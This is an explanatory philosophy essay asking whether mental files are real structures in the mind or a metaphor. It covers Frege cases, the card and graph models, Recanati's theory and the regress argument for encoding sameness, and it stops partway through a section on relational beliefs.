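# Are mental files real structures in the mind or a theoretical metaphor?

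## What is a mental file, and what was it meant to explain?

A mental file is a supposed item in the mind that collects what a person believes about one particular thing. A person would have a file on each friend, on each familiar mountain, on the planet Venus, and perhaps on herself. Philosophers of mind and language have used the idea since about 1970, mainly to explain how people think about particular things and how they can think about the same thing in two ways without realizing it is the same thing. The term began as a comparison with cards in a cabinet, and philosophers who use it still disagree about whether it now names something that minds actually contain.

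The idea of mental files responds to an older puzzle, which the logician Gottlob Frege raised in 1892. A rational thinker can think of one thing in two ways without realising that it is one thing, which philosophers call a Frege case. For example, Greek astronomers used the name Hesperus for a bright body that appears in the evening and Phosphorus for one that appears before dawn, but both are Venus. Goodsell (2013), in *Mental Files*, imagines a Thales who knows both names but not that they name the same planet. He accepts that Hesperus is bright and denies that Phosphorus is bright, so he affirms and denies the same property of the same planet without making an error of logic. He wants to see Hesperus and believes that he will see Phosphorus if he goes into the garden, yet he stays indoors. If he also believes that Phosphorus is large, he does not conclude that something is both bright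 and large.

If a belief involved only a thinker, a planet and a property, Thales would be contradicting himself. Frege therefore added the way in which the thinker thinks of the planet, its mode of presentation. Thales has two modes of presentation for Venus, which is why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would be news to him and "Hesperus is Hesperus" would not. Murez and Recanati (2016), in *Mental Files*, give two rules for anything that serves as a mode of presentation. First, a minimally rational person does not believe a thing to be F and also believe it not to be F under the same mode of presentation. Second, a thinker may conclude from "a is F" and "b is G" that something is both F and G only if "a" and "b" go with the same mode of presentation; otherwise she needs the extra premise that a = b. Someone who believes that Hesperus is bright and that Hesperus is large can conclude without this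 premise that something is both bright and large, which philosophers call trading on identity.

Thales can also illustrate singular thought. Looking up at dusk, he thinks, "That is bright." His thought is about Venus, however badly he might describe it. If he had thought, "The largest body in the heavens, whatever it may be, is bright," his thought would have been about whichever body fits the description. The first kind of thought, about a particular thing, is called singular, and the second is called descriptive. Goodman and Genone, in *Mental Files and Singular Thought*, draw the same contrast between thinking of Barack Obama and thinking of the 44th president, whoever that may be. They add that philosophers agree on little beyond this contrast. Some hold that a singular thought needs a real object, or some contact with it such as perception or memory, and others deny both.

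### From identity statements to a card machine

The image of a mental file entered philosophy as an answer to Frege's question about how an identity statement can be informative. H. P. Grice used the term "dossier" in 1969 for a set of descriptions that a thinker takes one thing to satisfy. Michael Lockwood's "Identity and Reference" (1971) applied the idea to conversation, and Coleman's *The Logical Problem of Identity* (2008) reconstructs the account in detail. A name that means something to a hearer gives access to a body of knowledge about its bearer, which Lockwood calls the hearer's mental file. A speaker who hopes to inform the hearer assumes that the hearer has a file the name will call up, and that this file lacks what the speaker is about to add.

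Lockwood's example is "Gaurisankar is Everest", which he treats as a true statement about one mountain with two names. The speaker assumes that the hearer has two files on the mountain, neither of which records that the other is about the same mountain. The speaker wants the hearer to merge them. "Everest is Everest" cannot prompt a merger, because any hearer with a file for "Everest" already has everything the sentence could add.

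P. F. Strawson illustrated this with an imagined machine in *Subject and Predicate in Logic and Grammar* (1974), in a passage that Goodman's survey *Mental Files* (2024) quotes at length. Strawson pictures a man as, in part, a machine that receives and stores knowledge, with one card for each cluster of knowledge about a particular item. When told that Caesar was bald, the machine withdraws the Caesar card, enters the new fact and returns the card to stock. When told that Caesar loved Brutus, it withdraws both men's cards and writes a cross-reference on each. When given an identity statement, it withdraws the cards for the two names, makes a single new card with both names and all the entries, and throws the old ones away. The stock of entries shrinks because duplicates drop out.

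Strawson wanted to correct the view that acquiring a belief always means adding a sentence to a list. On that view, it is hard to say which sentence a person adds when she learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus. On the card picture, she adds none and reorganises the information she already has. As Goodman observes, this shifts the question from what a person believes to how her beliefs are organised, and most later disputes about files concern how much significance to give that second question.

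### One set of cards

John Perry's 1980 paper "A Problem About Continued Belief", which Goodman also quotes, uses a more everyday set of cards, simple enough to follow through each operation that philosophers ascribe to files. On the first day of class a teacher writes a card for the student in the first seat to his left: a woman, blonde, short, born in Ottumwa, a psychology major, wearing a red sweater. Perry calls this opening a file. Later that day the teacher updates the file by erasing the entry about the seat and changing "has on a red sweater" to "once wore a red sweater". He still has the same card at the next lecture, when a short blonde woman with a psychology textbook sits down on his right, and the remaining entries allow him to ask whether she was born in Ottumwa.

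People can open a mental file for something they hear about, as well as for something they see. Murez and Recanati report that linguists who use the notion treat the choice between "a" and "the" as an instruction about files. If a colleague tells a teacher that a student has won a prize, the teacher should open a new file. If the colleague then says that the student is ill, the teacher should add this to the same file.

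Suppose the prizewinner is the woman from Ottumwa. Until the teacher finds this out, he has two cards for one person and is in a Frege case. He cannot conclude that a psychology major has won a prize, although both facts are in his cabinet. When the colleague tells him who won, Strawson's machine would merge the cards at once. Several later authors thought that too hasty. Recanati, in *Mental Files and Identity*, prefers an operation that Perry calls linking. The teacher clips the two cards together so that he can use the entries on both in one inference. He can remove the clip if his colleague turns out to be mistaken, whereas merged cards would be much harder to separate.

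The opposite mistake is to keep one file for two people, and correcting it requires splitting the file. Suppose two short blonde women take turns in that front seat, one a psychology major and the other a cellist, and the teacher has been entering facts about both on one card. He will infer that some psychology major plays the cello. Each entry is true of one of the women, and he has followed the rule for trading on identity, but his conclusion may still be false. When he discovers that there are two students, he has to make out two cards and decide which woman each fact concerns. A file therefore records what the thinker presumes about sameness, and the thinker can mistake two things for one or one thing for two.

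### Three jobs for files

Goodman finds three explanatory roles for files in this literature. She traces the most basic, joining beliefs in inference, to Kent Bach's *Thought and Reference* (1987). Bach recalls a boyhood friend, Dick Holloway, who lived three doors down the block, was in his third- or fourth-grade class, and said that the largest number is infinity twelve. From these beliefs Bach can conclude that a boy who lived three doors down had odd ideas about numbers, but only because he takes all of them to be about one boy. He might do this by holding a further belief for each pair, that this boy is that boy. Four beliefs would need six such additions, and a hundred would need 4,950. Bach thought it psychologically implausible that people represent all these identities one by one. On his account, having the beliefs in one file already amounts to believing the identities. John Campbell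 argued in the same year that separate identity beliefs would not be enough, however many a thinker had.

Philosophers call the relation between two of Bach's beliefs coordination, or de jure coreference, which means that their being about the same thing is built into how he represents it. The teacher's link between two cards is different because it rests on a judgement that he could withdraw while keeping both cards. Coordination matters for desire and action too. Thales stays out of the garden because his wish to see Hesperus and his belief about Phosphorus are not coordinated.

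Perry wanted files for a different purpose, to say when a person still holds an earlier belief. A later belief need not continue an earlier one just because both ascribe the same office to the same person. Last Wednesday a guest at a party came to believe that the man near the bar was the dean, and today she believes that the man at the podium is the dean. He is the same man, but she may have decided in the meantime that the man near the bar was not the dean, and then failed to recognise him at the podium. Thinking of something in the same way is not enough either. A person who believes on Monday that the storm will come tomorrow, and still believes on Tuesday that it will come tomorrow, has changed her mind. To keep Monday's belief, she must think on Tuesday that the storm will come today.

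On Perry's view, a later belief continues an earlier one if it developed from it through the right sort of causal chain inside the person's head, and beliefs connected this way belong to a single file. On Goodman's reading, the chain must come from a process aimed at keeping track of one thing. Someone then continues to believe that a certain man is the dean only if their file on him persists and "is the dean" stays in it throughout. Similarly, neither the student's seat nor the list of entries makes the card in Perry's classroom the same card on the second day.

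Finally, files were meant to explain singular thought, which is thinking of a thing directly rather than as whatever fits a description. Robin Jeshion and François Recanati both hold, for different reasons, that all and only singular thoughts use files. Graeme Forbes gave an example in 1990 that supports this view. Someone believes that the official winner of the next election in Louisiana will be the candidate who gets the most votes. He knows he has no particular politician in mind, so he has no reason to open a dossier labelled "official winner" and collect facts in it. Jeshion generalises that the mind organises singular thoughts into something like file folders, while descriptive thoughts occur one by one. The cards give a further reason to link files with singular thought. A card remains a card on the same woman even if every entry is false or its owner eventually replaces them all,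 so it too seems to be about her directly.

The link with singular thought is the most open to objection of the three claims. Forbes's voter is not trying to keep track of anybody, but Goodman points out that someone could think of a thing purely by description and also keep track of it. A detective who knows a burglar only as whoever did the five break-ins on Elm Street will add to her notes for months, revise them, and draw conclusions that treat all the entries as being about one person. She seems to need a card as much as Perry's teacher does. Grice's dossiers, the earliest in this tradition, were collections of descriptions. Even if the link with singular thought fails, the first two jobs remain, because a thinker has to join her beliefs about a thing and carry them forward however she picks that thing out.

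### Recanati's files

Recanati set out the most developed version of the theory in his book *Mental Files* (2012) and in several papers, and critics usually target this version. He starts from a weakness in Frege's view that modes of presentation are descriptions that only one thing fits. Recanati gives three sorts of case in which people think of a thing without having any such description.

A person can see an object and wonder about it without knowing what it is. Someone who knows only that Cicero was a famous Roman orator, which is true of many people, can still refer to him by name, because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to him. And for any description, a person can wonder whether she herself fits it, so no description can be what she means by "I". A defender of Frege can reply that in the case of perception, the description is "what I am now seeing". Recanati answers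 that this asks too much of the thinker, who can see a thing and mistake it for another without thinking about the fact that she is seeing it.

Recanati concludes that some modes of presentation are not descriptions, and that these are mental files. A file refers to a thing because the thinker has what Recanati calls an epistemically rewarding relation to it, a link such as seeing or remembering the thing, through which she can gain information about it. Holding a stone is such a link, since it gives her information about the stone's weight. Having heard of Cicero from other speakers is another. The file stores information gained through the link, but the link alone determines what the file is about. If the woman in the classroom was really born in Des Moines, the teacher's card contains an error about her; it does not become a card about some short blonde psychologist from Ottumwa.

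The relation also determines the file's type. Leonardi (2013), in *Mental Files*, a review of the book, explains that Recanati's model here is David Kaplan's theory of indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "that" whose reference shifts with the occasion. The word "I" has a constant meaning, roughly the person who is speaking, but refers to a particular person each time it is used. Similarly, each type of file has a constant role, to hold information gained through one type of relation, and an individual file refers to whatever the thinker bears that relation to in that instance. A demonstrative file, such as the one that goes with "that man", lasts only as long as the thinker can see or otherwise attend to the man. When contact ends, its information passes to a file that draws on memory, which may in turn give way to one based on her ability to recognise him.

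Other files do not depend on any one channel. A person's file on Mont Blanc may include both what she sees from the valley and what she reads in a guidebook. Recanati calls such a file an encyclopedia entry and gives it a more abstract basis. The file x is about the thing y provided that some epistemically rewarding relation R connects them, or ∃R (Rxy). He accepts Strawson's norm of one card for each thing only for these entries.

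With the other types, a thinker can properly have several files on one thing, and may know that they are about the same thing. In Recanati's example, someone sees a man cutting his grass and recognises him as Noam Chomsky. The observer now has a perceptual file on the man in front of him, linked to a standing file on Chomsky. Having both is not a mistake, because he stands in two relations to Chomsky at once. Two cards for one man in Strawson's machine were a sign of ignorance, but on Recanati's theory two files need not be, so the number of files a person has doesn't show how many things she believes there are.

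The SELF file, which matters especially for what follows, is the file that a thinker is said to use in thinking of herself as "I". It rests on identity, a relation that everyone bears to one person and can never lose. Through this relation she learns things about herself in ways she can learn them about nobody else, for instance by feeling the position of her own limbs. Other facts enter the file less directly. Recanati knows his date of birth from what people told him, as he knows anybody else's, and it enters the file because he judges that he is the person in question. In Kaplan's example, a man sees in a mirror someone whose trousers are on fire and does not realise that he is looking at himself. This is a Frege case about oneself. The man thinks that *his* trousers are on fire, using a demonstrative file, and does not act as he would if he thought that *mine* are.

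Leonardi admired the book but doubted that the file itself explains anything. He objected that the information in the file is what allows a person to recognise a thing, and the file merely keeps that information together. The labels for the types of file do not explain the corresponding abilities either. For example, saying that repeated meetings produce a recognitional file does not explain how recognition works.

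The earlier authors had claimed less. Perry said he had no idea how a brain might realise a system of files, and offered his cards as an analogy. Strawson described a map as an alternative to his card machine. Each dot on the map stands for a thing a person knows about, and lines from the dots represent what the person knows. A line labelled "loved" joins Caesar's dot to Brutus's, while a line labelled "was bald" leaves Caesar's dot and connects to no other dot. When the person learns that two of these things are identical, one dot replaces their two. The map accounts for identity statements exactly as the cards do, without placing anything inside anything else.

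Goodman and Genone say the theory can be read as a model that helps to systematise and predict what people do, or as a claim that files are internal representations with counterparts in the nervous system. Thales stays indoors and Perry's teacher recognises his student on either reading, so these examples don't settle whether the theory describes how minds are built.

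## What would make files real structures rather than a way of talking?

Examples like those of Thales and Perry's teacher don't settle whether mental files are real, so a philosopher who holds that minds contain something file-like needs an argument that thinking could not work without it. John Campbell's 1987 paper "Is Sense Transparent?" offers the strongest candidate. It argues against the idea that people keep track of sameness by having beliefs that state it.

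### Why sameness cannot always be stated

Goodsell sets out the argument using a thinker called Chris, who believes that Hesperus is bright and that Hesperus is large, and concludes that something is both bright and large. It is not enough that both beliefs are about Venus, since Thales's were too. Chris must somehow take his two beliefs to be about the same thing. Suppose he can do this only by also believing that Hesperus is Hesperus.

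This belief helps only if Chris takes the Hesperus in it to be both the one he believes is bright and the one he believes is large. By the same supposition, he needs another belief for each of these. He began with one gap between two beliefs and now has two gaps among three. Each round of filling gaps doubles their number, so after n rounds there are 2ⁿ, and he is no closer to a justified conclusion.

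So at some point Chris has to treat two beliefs as being about the same thing without a further belief that they are. Goodman calls this encoding sameness without explicitly representing it, and notes that written languages do it all the time. In a logic textbook, "Fa" and "Ga" are about the same thing because the same letter occurs in both. The proof has no line stating that the two "a"s stand for the same thing, and such a line would contain more letters that also had to be read as standing for that thing.

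A vast memory would answer Bach's worry about the number of identity beliefs, but it would not help Chris, because every belief he adds raises the same difficulty again. Making the extra beliefs unconscious would not help either. As Goodsell points out, the regress threatens the justification of the inference, and an unconscious premise has to be connected to the others just as a conscious one does.

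She also finds two gaps in the usual presentation of the argument. One is that Chris might believe that his mental symbol for Hesperus in one belief and his mental symbol for Hesperus in the other refer to the same thing. This belief is about the two symbols and doesn't mention the planet, so it adds no third mention of Hesperus to connect with the other two, and the regress doesn't start.

Goodsell replies that combining information about one thing is too common for beliefs about symbols to explain it. She borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which someone perceives that one thing is orange, another round, another sweet-smelling, another the size of a fist and another within reach. Only by treating all of these as one thing can the person understand that there is an orange to pick up. Infants and animals do this too, and there is little reason to credit them with beliefs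 about their own symbols. If they don't need such beliefs, adults presumably don't either. Even if Chris has a belief about symbols, he can use it only by treating the symbol it mentions as the one in his belief about brightness. He must do that without yet another belief, so the proposal still leaves something unstated.

The other gap is that the argument proves only that a thinker must sometimes rely on unstated sameness. This might happen only between an ordinary belief and an identity belief, never directly between two ordinary beliefs. Goodsell does not prove otherwise. She relies on introspection, arguing that people do not notice themselves supplying identities when they reason about a friend, and that there is no reason to think introspection misleads them here. The argument therefore strongly supports the claim that minds encode sameness somewhere, but gives weaker support to the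 claim that everyday reasoning depends on it.

### One student, four encodings

A file would be one way to encode sameness, but there are others. Suppose Perry's teacher now has ten beliefs about the student from Ottumwa. He believes that she is a woman, is blonde, is short, was born in Ottumwa, is studying psychology, once wore a red sweater, is left-handed, cycles to class, has a twin brother and likes to argue. He can combine any of these beliefs with any other. His mind might make this possible in at least four ways.

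A teacher's mind might hold ten separate beliefs about a student, each something like a sentence. The same symbol would stand for the student in every one, and nothing else would link them.

The mind might instead link beliefs in pairs. Each belief would have its own symbol for the student, and a link would connect it to every other belief about the student. Ten beliefs would need 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 links. These links are not further beliefs, so they don't start Campbell's regress.

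A graph is a third possibility. Strawson's map of dots and lines was an early version, and Goodman compares it with the graphs in the philosopher James Pryor's "Mental Graphs" (2016). In Pryor's graphs, a point represents a thing, and the edges that meet at the point represent its properties and its relations to other things. The teacher would have one point with ten edges attached, while Thales would have two points for Venus. Pryor leaves open how a mind would realise this structure.

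Finally, the teacher might have a single card for the student, with ten entries such as "born in Ottumwa" and "left-handed". The entries need no symbol for the student, because being on her card makes them about her.

Suppose he also has six beliefs about the prizewinner his colleague mentioned: that she won a prize, is ill, speaks Danish, works in a bakery, plays chess and is afraid of dogs. He then learns that the prizewinner is the student from Ottumwa, and his mind merges the two groups of beliefs completely.

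| Encoding | Ten beliefs about the student | After merging in six more |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated symbol | One symbol, occurring ten times | Six symbols replaced; one symbol, occurring sixteen times |
| Links between pairs | 45 links | 60 new links, 120 in all |
| Graph | One point with ten lines | One point with sixteen lines |
| Card | One card with ten entries | One new card with sixteen entries |

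The 60 new links connect each of the ten old beliefs with each of the six others. The ten already had 45 links among themselves and the six had 15, so the total is 120.

All four encodings let the teacher draw the same inferences. Before the merger, he can conclude that someone left-handed was born in Ottumwa, but not that someone born in Ottumwa speaks Danish. Afterwards he can conclude both. Under each encoding, he starts in a Frege case and is out of it by the end, and none of his beliefs states that the student is herself. So we can't determine which encoding people use from what they can and cannot infer.

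Bach's point about numbers does not favor the card over the alternatives either. It counts against linking every pair of beliefs, but a repeated symbol avoids all those links about as well as a card does. Even a system of links can be small if the mind can pass from one link to the next along a chain. Ten beliefs then need nine links, six need five, and one more joins the two groups, for a total of 15 links instead of 120.

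Differences could show up if the teacher is interrupted. Suppose he has made only forty of the sixty new links, and his mind does not follow chains. He might conclude that someone born in Ottumwa speaks Danish but fail to conclude that someone left-handed does, although he knows that someone born in Ottumwa is left-handed. With a repeated symbol, an interruption could also leave the job half done, but it would not produce this pattern, because once the belief about Danish had the new symbol, it would combine with all ten of the others. If his mind turned two points into one in a single step, there would be no halfway stage.

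Damage would also distinguish these encodings. If the teacher lost a card, he would lose every belief on it. If he lost a point in a graph, he would keep the ten predicates but have nothing for them to describe. Losing a link would separate one pair of beliefs, and corrupting a symbol would cut one belief off from the rest. If the beliefs themselves disappeared, an empty card or a point with no lines could remain and take new ones, but a link could not exist without the beliefs it connects.

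Timing might also help distinguish cards from repeated symbols. A person who has found a card has all its entries at hand, whereas someone who relies on a repeated symbol may have to search all their beliefs for its other occurrences. But if the mind also kept an index of where each symbol occurs, the symbols would be as quick to use as a card. In general, an encoding yields predictions only when combined with an account of the processes that operate on it, so a theorist can often reconcile the encoding with contrary evidence by changing that account.

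Goodsell treats both a "node" picture, which corresponds to the graph, and a "token" picture, which corresponds to the repeated symbol, as versions of file theory, though she knew of nobody who had explicitly described the repeated symbol as a file. She later remarks that the token version looks like little more than the language of thought hypothesis, Jerry Fodor's view that thinking works with sentence-like mental symbols. On the token version, inferring from Campbell's argument that there are files establishes only that thoughts have parts that can recur in other thoughts.

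### Four readings of "there are files"

What it takes for files to be real depends on how much someone means by saying that they exist. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information, and they help to separate the possible claims. The computational level covers what the system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it takes, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A shop till and a child with a pencil both add prices, so they are alike at the computational level, but they may use different numerals and procedures, and they certainly have different parts.

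"There are files" could mean any of the following.

1. *Files are an image only.* People treat several thoughts as being about one thing, which is filing, and the word "file" is a convenient way of describing this. A finished theory would not mention files. To show that this is right, one would rewrite every explanation that uses the word and find that the rewritten versions explain and predict just as much, at all three of Marr's levels.
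2. *A file is a pattern of dispositions.* The teacher has a file on the student if he is disposed to combine certain beliefs in inference, to revise them in the light of one another, and to bring them to bear when he meets her. This is a claim at the computational level, and evidence about behaviour could establish it, provided that the dispositions go together across different tasks.
3. *A file is a lasting mental particular that causes the pattern.* There is one item in the teacher's mind that one could count, that can outlast the beliefs connected with it, and that explains why they are connected. This is a claim at the algorithmic level. Good evidence would be that interfering with the item disrupts all his reasoning about the student and leaves his reasoning about other people alone, and that the same item remains after he has replaced his beliefs about her.
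4. *A file is a particular with container structure.* In addition, the item holds the beliefs inside it. This is a more specific claim at the algorithmic level, about the format of storage. To show that it is true, one would have to find that a person reaches the beliefs by way of the item, and that removing the item removes the beliefs too, where removing a point from a graph would merely disconnect them.

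The container reading implies the particular reading, which implies the pattern reading. The image and pattern readings are closer to each other than either is to the rest. Someone who thinks files are only an image can accept every disposition on the list and still deny that "file" adds anything to it. The pattern reading has more substance if knowing some of the dispositions lets us predict the others. If the teacher combined two beliefs in inference but never revised one in light of the other, it would be hard to say whether he had one file or two, and better to describe inference and revision separately.

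Campbell's argument supports the pattern reading, at least where a thinker relies, without stating it, on two thoughts being about the same thing. It does not establish the particular reading, because links between pairs would also stop the regress, and no single one of the 45 links could be the file. The repeated symbol is a borderline case. It occurs in ten of the teacher's beliefs, and it is a further question whether anything lasting that has effects, such as a stored master copy, lies behind those occurrences. Of the four, only the graph and the card clearly include an individual item for each thing the teacher believes exists, and only the card has container structure.

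None of the readings requires a file to occupy one spot in the brain. A computer document can be stored in pieces across a disk and still be one document, because the machine can open, copy and delete it as a unit. Brain evidence would bear on the particular reading if it showed which physical states play the item's role. Ignorance about the brain is not evidence against such an item. Similarly, a person can learn how a program works without knowing anything about chips.

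Evidence from behaviour faces a harder problem, because systems with different kinds of files may behave alike. In *Indexicality, Transparency, and Mental Files*, Ball illustrates this with two computers that store information about different times. One has a temporary file for the present moment. At every tick of its clock, it copies the contents into a new permanent file and empties the temporary one. The other has no temporary file. At every tick, it opens a new permanent file numbered with the clock's latest reading, and it puts any new information about the present into the file with the highest number. Ball uses this comparison to argue against Recanati's claim that permanent files are based on temporary ones like "now" and "that".

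Ball then considers the defence that someone could describe the second computer differently, saying that each new file begins as a "now" file and becomes a permanent file at the next tick. He looks for a difference between the descriptions in a case about people. A man sees a grey bird. He remembers a bird eating fish last Tuesday and wrongly takes it to be this one. A friend tells him that the bird is a fulmar, but she is watching another bird. He puts all this in one file and concludes that some fulmars eat fish. It's unclear which bird, if any, the file is now about, and each description can be made to fit whatever answer seems right. One appeals to whichever source dominates the file, and the other says that the file has changed its type. Ball concludes that almost any system would allow both descriptions.

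Both descriptions assume that there are files, so Ball's example does not count against files. But it gives reason to separate questions about a mechanism from questions about how to describe it. An engineer who opened the computers could tell which of them has a temporary store that empties at every tick. Opening the second one would not show whether to call its newest file temporary, since the mechanism is the same on either description. The particular and container readings are worth disputing only so far as the dispute is about mechanism, and someone who defends them should be able to say what a mind with files would have inside it that a mind without them would lack.

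### Where the authors stand

Perry's and Strawson's accounts require little structure in the mind. Perry said he had no idea how a brain might realise files, but this remark concerns Marr's implementational level, and he could have made it while firmly believing that files are lasting particulars. He does require a causal chain between earlier and later beliefs. This is more than a pattern of dispositions, because it concerns how the beliefs came about, but it doesn't require a separate item to which they all attach. Strawson's map has no containers, and Goodman notes that one might therefore take container structure to be inessential to Strawson's view, as Millikan does.

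Goodsell's core account is the fullest statement of what file theorists have in common. It holds that files play the role of modes of presentation, and that a thinker treats the beliefs in one file as being about one thing. Whatever a thinker treats as being about one thing is either in one file or in files that she has linked. Goodsell includes linked files because people can suppose an identity without accepting it. Mary might wonder idly whether the comedian John Cleese is Lord Lucan, the British earl who vanished in 1974, and draw conclusions from the idea without putting the two men in one file. The account also holds that a file fixes what the beliefs in it are about, and that files are mental particulars, meaning that they are concrete and belong to individual thinkers. Two people who believe all the same things about Venus therefore each have their own file.

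Put this way, the core account looks like the particular reading. To test how much depends on the word "file", Goodsell replaces it with an invented term for whatever mental representation plays the role of a mode of presentation, and all five claims still hold. She therefore accepts a thin account, which says that something plays this role, but rejects a thick one, which adds that the comparison with a filing system is illuminating. Views on which a file contains its beliefs have trouble with beliefs about two people at once, and the points or symbols she prefers have little in common with folders.

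She is also unsure that files last. She thinks philosophers have a fair grasp of what it is to have two files at one moment, but a poor grasp of what makes a file today the same as a file last year. People would go on talking about pains and words even if nobody could define them, but philosophers invented the term "file", and in her view they should use it only if they can say what it refers to. On the four readings, her core account therefore commits her to particulars at a time and leaves their persistence unexplained.

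Recanati goes furthest. In a 2016 passage quoted by Goodman, he prefers to think of files as akin to containers, each with an identity that does not depend on its contents. He also calls them concrete particulars, a phrase he takes from Mark Crimmins and Perry. Murez and Recanati distinguish the file itself, as a mental particular, from the relations it rests on and the information it carries. This is the particular reading, and the comparison to containers adds the container reading. But Goodman observes that Murez and Recanati also call the graph picture an elaboration of the file framework, although a point in a graph contains nothing. This suggests that the lasting particular matters more to Recanati's theory than the container does. Ball likewise thinks that Recanati's main claims do not depend on the metaphor.

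Goodman's survey closes with a range of interpretations and does not choose among them. At one end, Recanati takes files to be concrete containers. At the other, Goodman and Aidan Gray argue that minds do filing without files. They take files to be useful metaphors that a final statement of the theory would leave out, which puts them with the image reading. Between these, Clarke argued in 2022 that the theory should keep files, though on Goodman's reading he seems not to require that they have container structure.

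### Crane's files and Azzouni's objection

The philosopher Tim Crane is easy to misplace on this scale because he describes some of the apparatus in this debate as models. In *The Singularity of Singular Thought*, Crane (2011) asks what distinguishes thinking "someone stole my wallet" from thinking "that man stole my wallet". In the second case the thinker has one particular person in mind. Crane denies that such a thought needs a real object or any special contact with one. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier introduced the name "Vulcan" for a planet between Mercury and the Sun. No such planet exists, but Crane holds that Le Verrier was thinking about one particular planet, just as he was when he thought about Neptune. In an example Crane takes from Jeshion, an adopted man who longs to meet his biological mother has a particular person in mind, though he has never perceived, remembered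 or heard from her.

Crane treats propositions, the abstract objects philosophers use to specify what someone believes, as models. For him, relating Le Verrier's belief to a proposition is like modelling a weather system. The model simplifies, and some of its features correspond to features of the real thing. But he thinks the basic facts about Le Verrier's mind concern his episodes of thinking, not his relation to a proposition. In discussing these episodes, Crane writes that he, like many others, finds it useful to think of the relevant representations as mental files, and he bases the difference between singular and general thought on these files.

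He explains the difference between singular and general files by how a thinker would handle new information. Suppose someone thinks that the twins Ryan and Brian are one man and has one file for both. When she learns that they are twins, that file splits, but any file she has on what it is to be a twin stays as it was. A person who came to believe that the earth has another natural satellite would open a new file for it, because she can conceive of more than one thing being a satellite of the earth but not of more than one thing being the moon. On this account, a thought is singular because of what the thinker is disposed to do with the file, and not just because she has one, since there are general files as well.

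Crane's 2011 argument therefore commits him at least to the pattern reading. His talk of files that split and stay the same is also consistent with files being lasting particulars, but he does not argue that they are separate items that cause the dispositions, and "useful" is a cautious word. Files play a real part in his explanation, but he leaves their nature largely open.

In a reply published with Crane's paper, Jody Azzouni discussed the word "singular". A person can have several particular things in mind together. Goodsell reports that Azzouni's example was a file on the Young Hegelians, a circle of German philosophers of the 1830s and 1840s, and that he refused to treat it as a file on a single object, such as the set of them. This is a problem for Crane's test. If the thinker need only be able to conceive of something else being what the file is about, the file passes, although it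 is about many people. If the file must be about exactly one thing, it fails, although the thinker has particular people in mind just as she does when she thinks of one of them. In a note to the published paper, Crane accepts that his account does not separate singular files from plural ones and hopes that he can modify it. The objection concerns how many things a file can be about, and it is equally awkward whether files are patterns of dispositions or particulars.

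## Does it make literal sense to say that beliefs are contained in a file?

Of the four readings, only the container reading holds that a file literally has things inside it. Philosophers who have tried to take "in the file" literally have found cases where it gives odd answers, and some of these cases are awkward even for theorists who don't use containers.

File theorists use the idea that beliefs are "in" a file to explain certain inferences. Goodman and Gray, in *Mental Filing*, state the rule that these theorists seem to rely on: a thinker can trade on the identity of a thing in two of her attitudes if and only if one file contains the predicates of both. An attitude here is a state such as a belief, desire or supposition, and a predicate is the mental counterpart of a phrase like "is bright". Perry's teacher can conclude that a psychology major comes from Ottumwa because both predicates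 are on one card. If containment is to explain inferences like this, it has to apply wherever people make them.

### The file in the belief and the belief in the file

Goodman and Gray credit the first puzzle to Andrew Woodfield, who raised it in 1991. Suppose the teacher believes that the student is left-handed. On the file theory, he has this belief because his file on her contains the predicate "is left-handed", so the belief seems to be in the file. But the file also functions as a name, standing for the student in his thinking just as "she" does in the sentence "She is left-handed", so it ought to be one part of the belief. The file and the belief would then contain each other, which is impossible if "contain" is meant literally.

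A file theorist can reply that the file contains only the predicate, and that the belief is the larger state made up of the file with that predicate in it. The file is then part of the belief but does not contain it. This seems to me enough to remove the circle, though it means that "beliefs in a file" is shorthand.

A smaller difficulty is that if the whole file is part of the belief that the student is left-handed, then so are its nine other entries, and erasing "cycles to class" would change that belief. The theorist needs something that stands for the student without including the entries. In 2013, while answering a different objection, about how files last, Recanati proposed pairing each body of information with a referential index, which works like an address and gives access to whichever file currently bears it. If only the index is part of the belief, the other entries are not. But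 an index that occurs in all ten of the teacher's beliefs looks very much like the repeated symbol, which needs no container.

### Symbols and what they mean

Ninan (2013), in *On Recanati's Mental Files*, makes a related complaint about what goes into a file, which is that Recanati doesn't clearly distinguish mental symbols from their contents. Recanati says that files store information, but he puts predicates in them, and predicates are representations. The word "bald" on Strawson's Caesar card, for example, is a mark in ink, and a French speaker could record the same information about Caesar with a different mark. Ninan still thinks that readers can follow much of the book without settling the matter.

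Coliva and Belleri (2013), in *Some Observations on François Recanati's Mental Files*, make a similar complaint about the file itself. Recanati sometimes describes it as a Fregean sense, which determines what a thought is about, but elsewhere he compares it to a term in Fodor's language of thought. Fodor's terms differ only in form, and no sense determines what they refer to.

The distinction matters here because "in" has one meaning for symbols and another for thoughts. A word is in a list if someone has written it there. The idea of baldness is in the thought that Caesar was bald because it helps make up that thought. Woodfield's puzzle depends on switching between these meanings, because the belief was supposed to be in the file as an entry is in a list, and the file was supposed to be in the belief as an idea is in a thought.

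Recanati replied to his critics that "mode of presentation" names the role of allowing a rational person to take conflicting attitudes towards one thing, and he claims that a mental symbol fills this role. He uses an example from one of those critics, Peter Pagin. A woman sees a moth in her kitchen, mistakes it for two moths, and opens a file for each. Both files rest on the same sort of relation to the same moth and may have the same entries, yet she can wonder whether one moth has some feature that the other lacks. Since the files need not differ in meaning, Recanati concludes that distinguishing modes of presentation finely enough requires individual items in the mind.

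Recanati still gives files a meaning, at two levels. A file's secondary content is the thing it refers to. Its primary content comes from its type and amounts to a presupposition that the thinker stands in the right sort of relation to something. Le Verrier's file on Vulcan had primary content but no secondary content, because Vulcan did not exist. Recanati distinguishes both kinds of content from the information in the file.

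This answers Coliva and Belleri fairly well, since one item can be a symbol and also play a role that Frege assigned to senses. Ninan's complaint can be met with more careful wording. A file contains symbols and thereby carries information, as a card does by having ink on it. Anyone who thinks that files are particulars that serve as modes of presentation has to give some answer like this, even if they think of the particular as a point in a graph. The question doesn't arise on the image and pattern readings, because they include no item that could be confused with its meaning.

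### Which file has "Ann taught Bob"?

Carol believes that Ann taught Bob, and she has a file on each of them. She could enter "taught Bob" in Ann's file, "Ann taught him" in Bob's, or both. Goodman and Gray point out that the file theory does not make clear which she should do.

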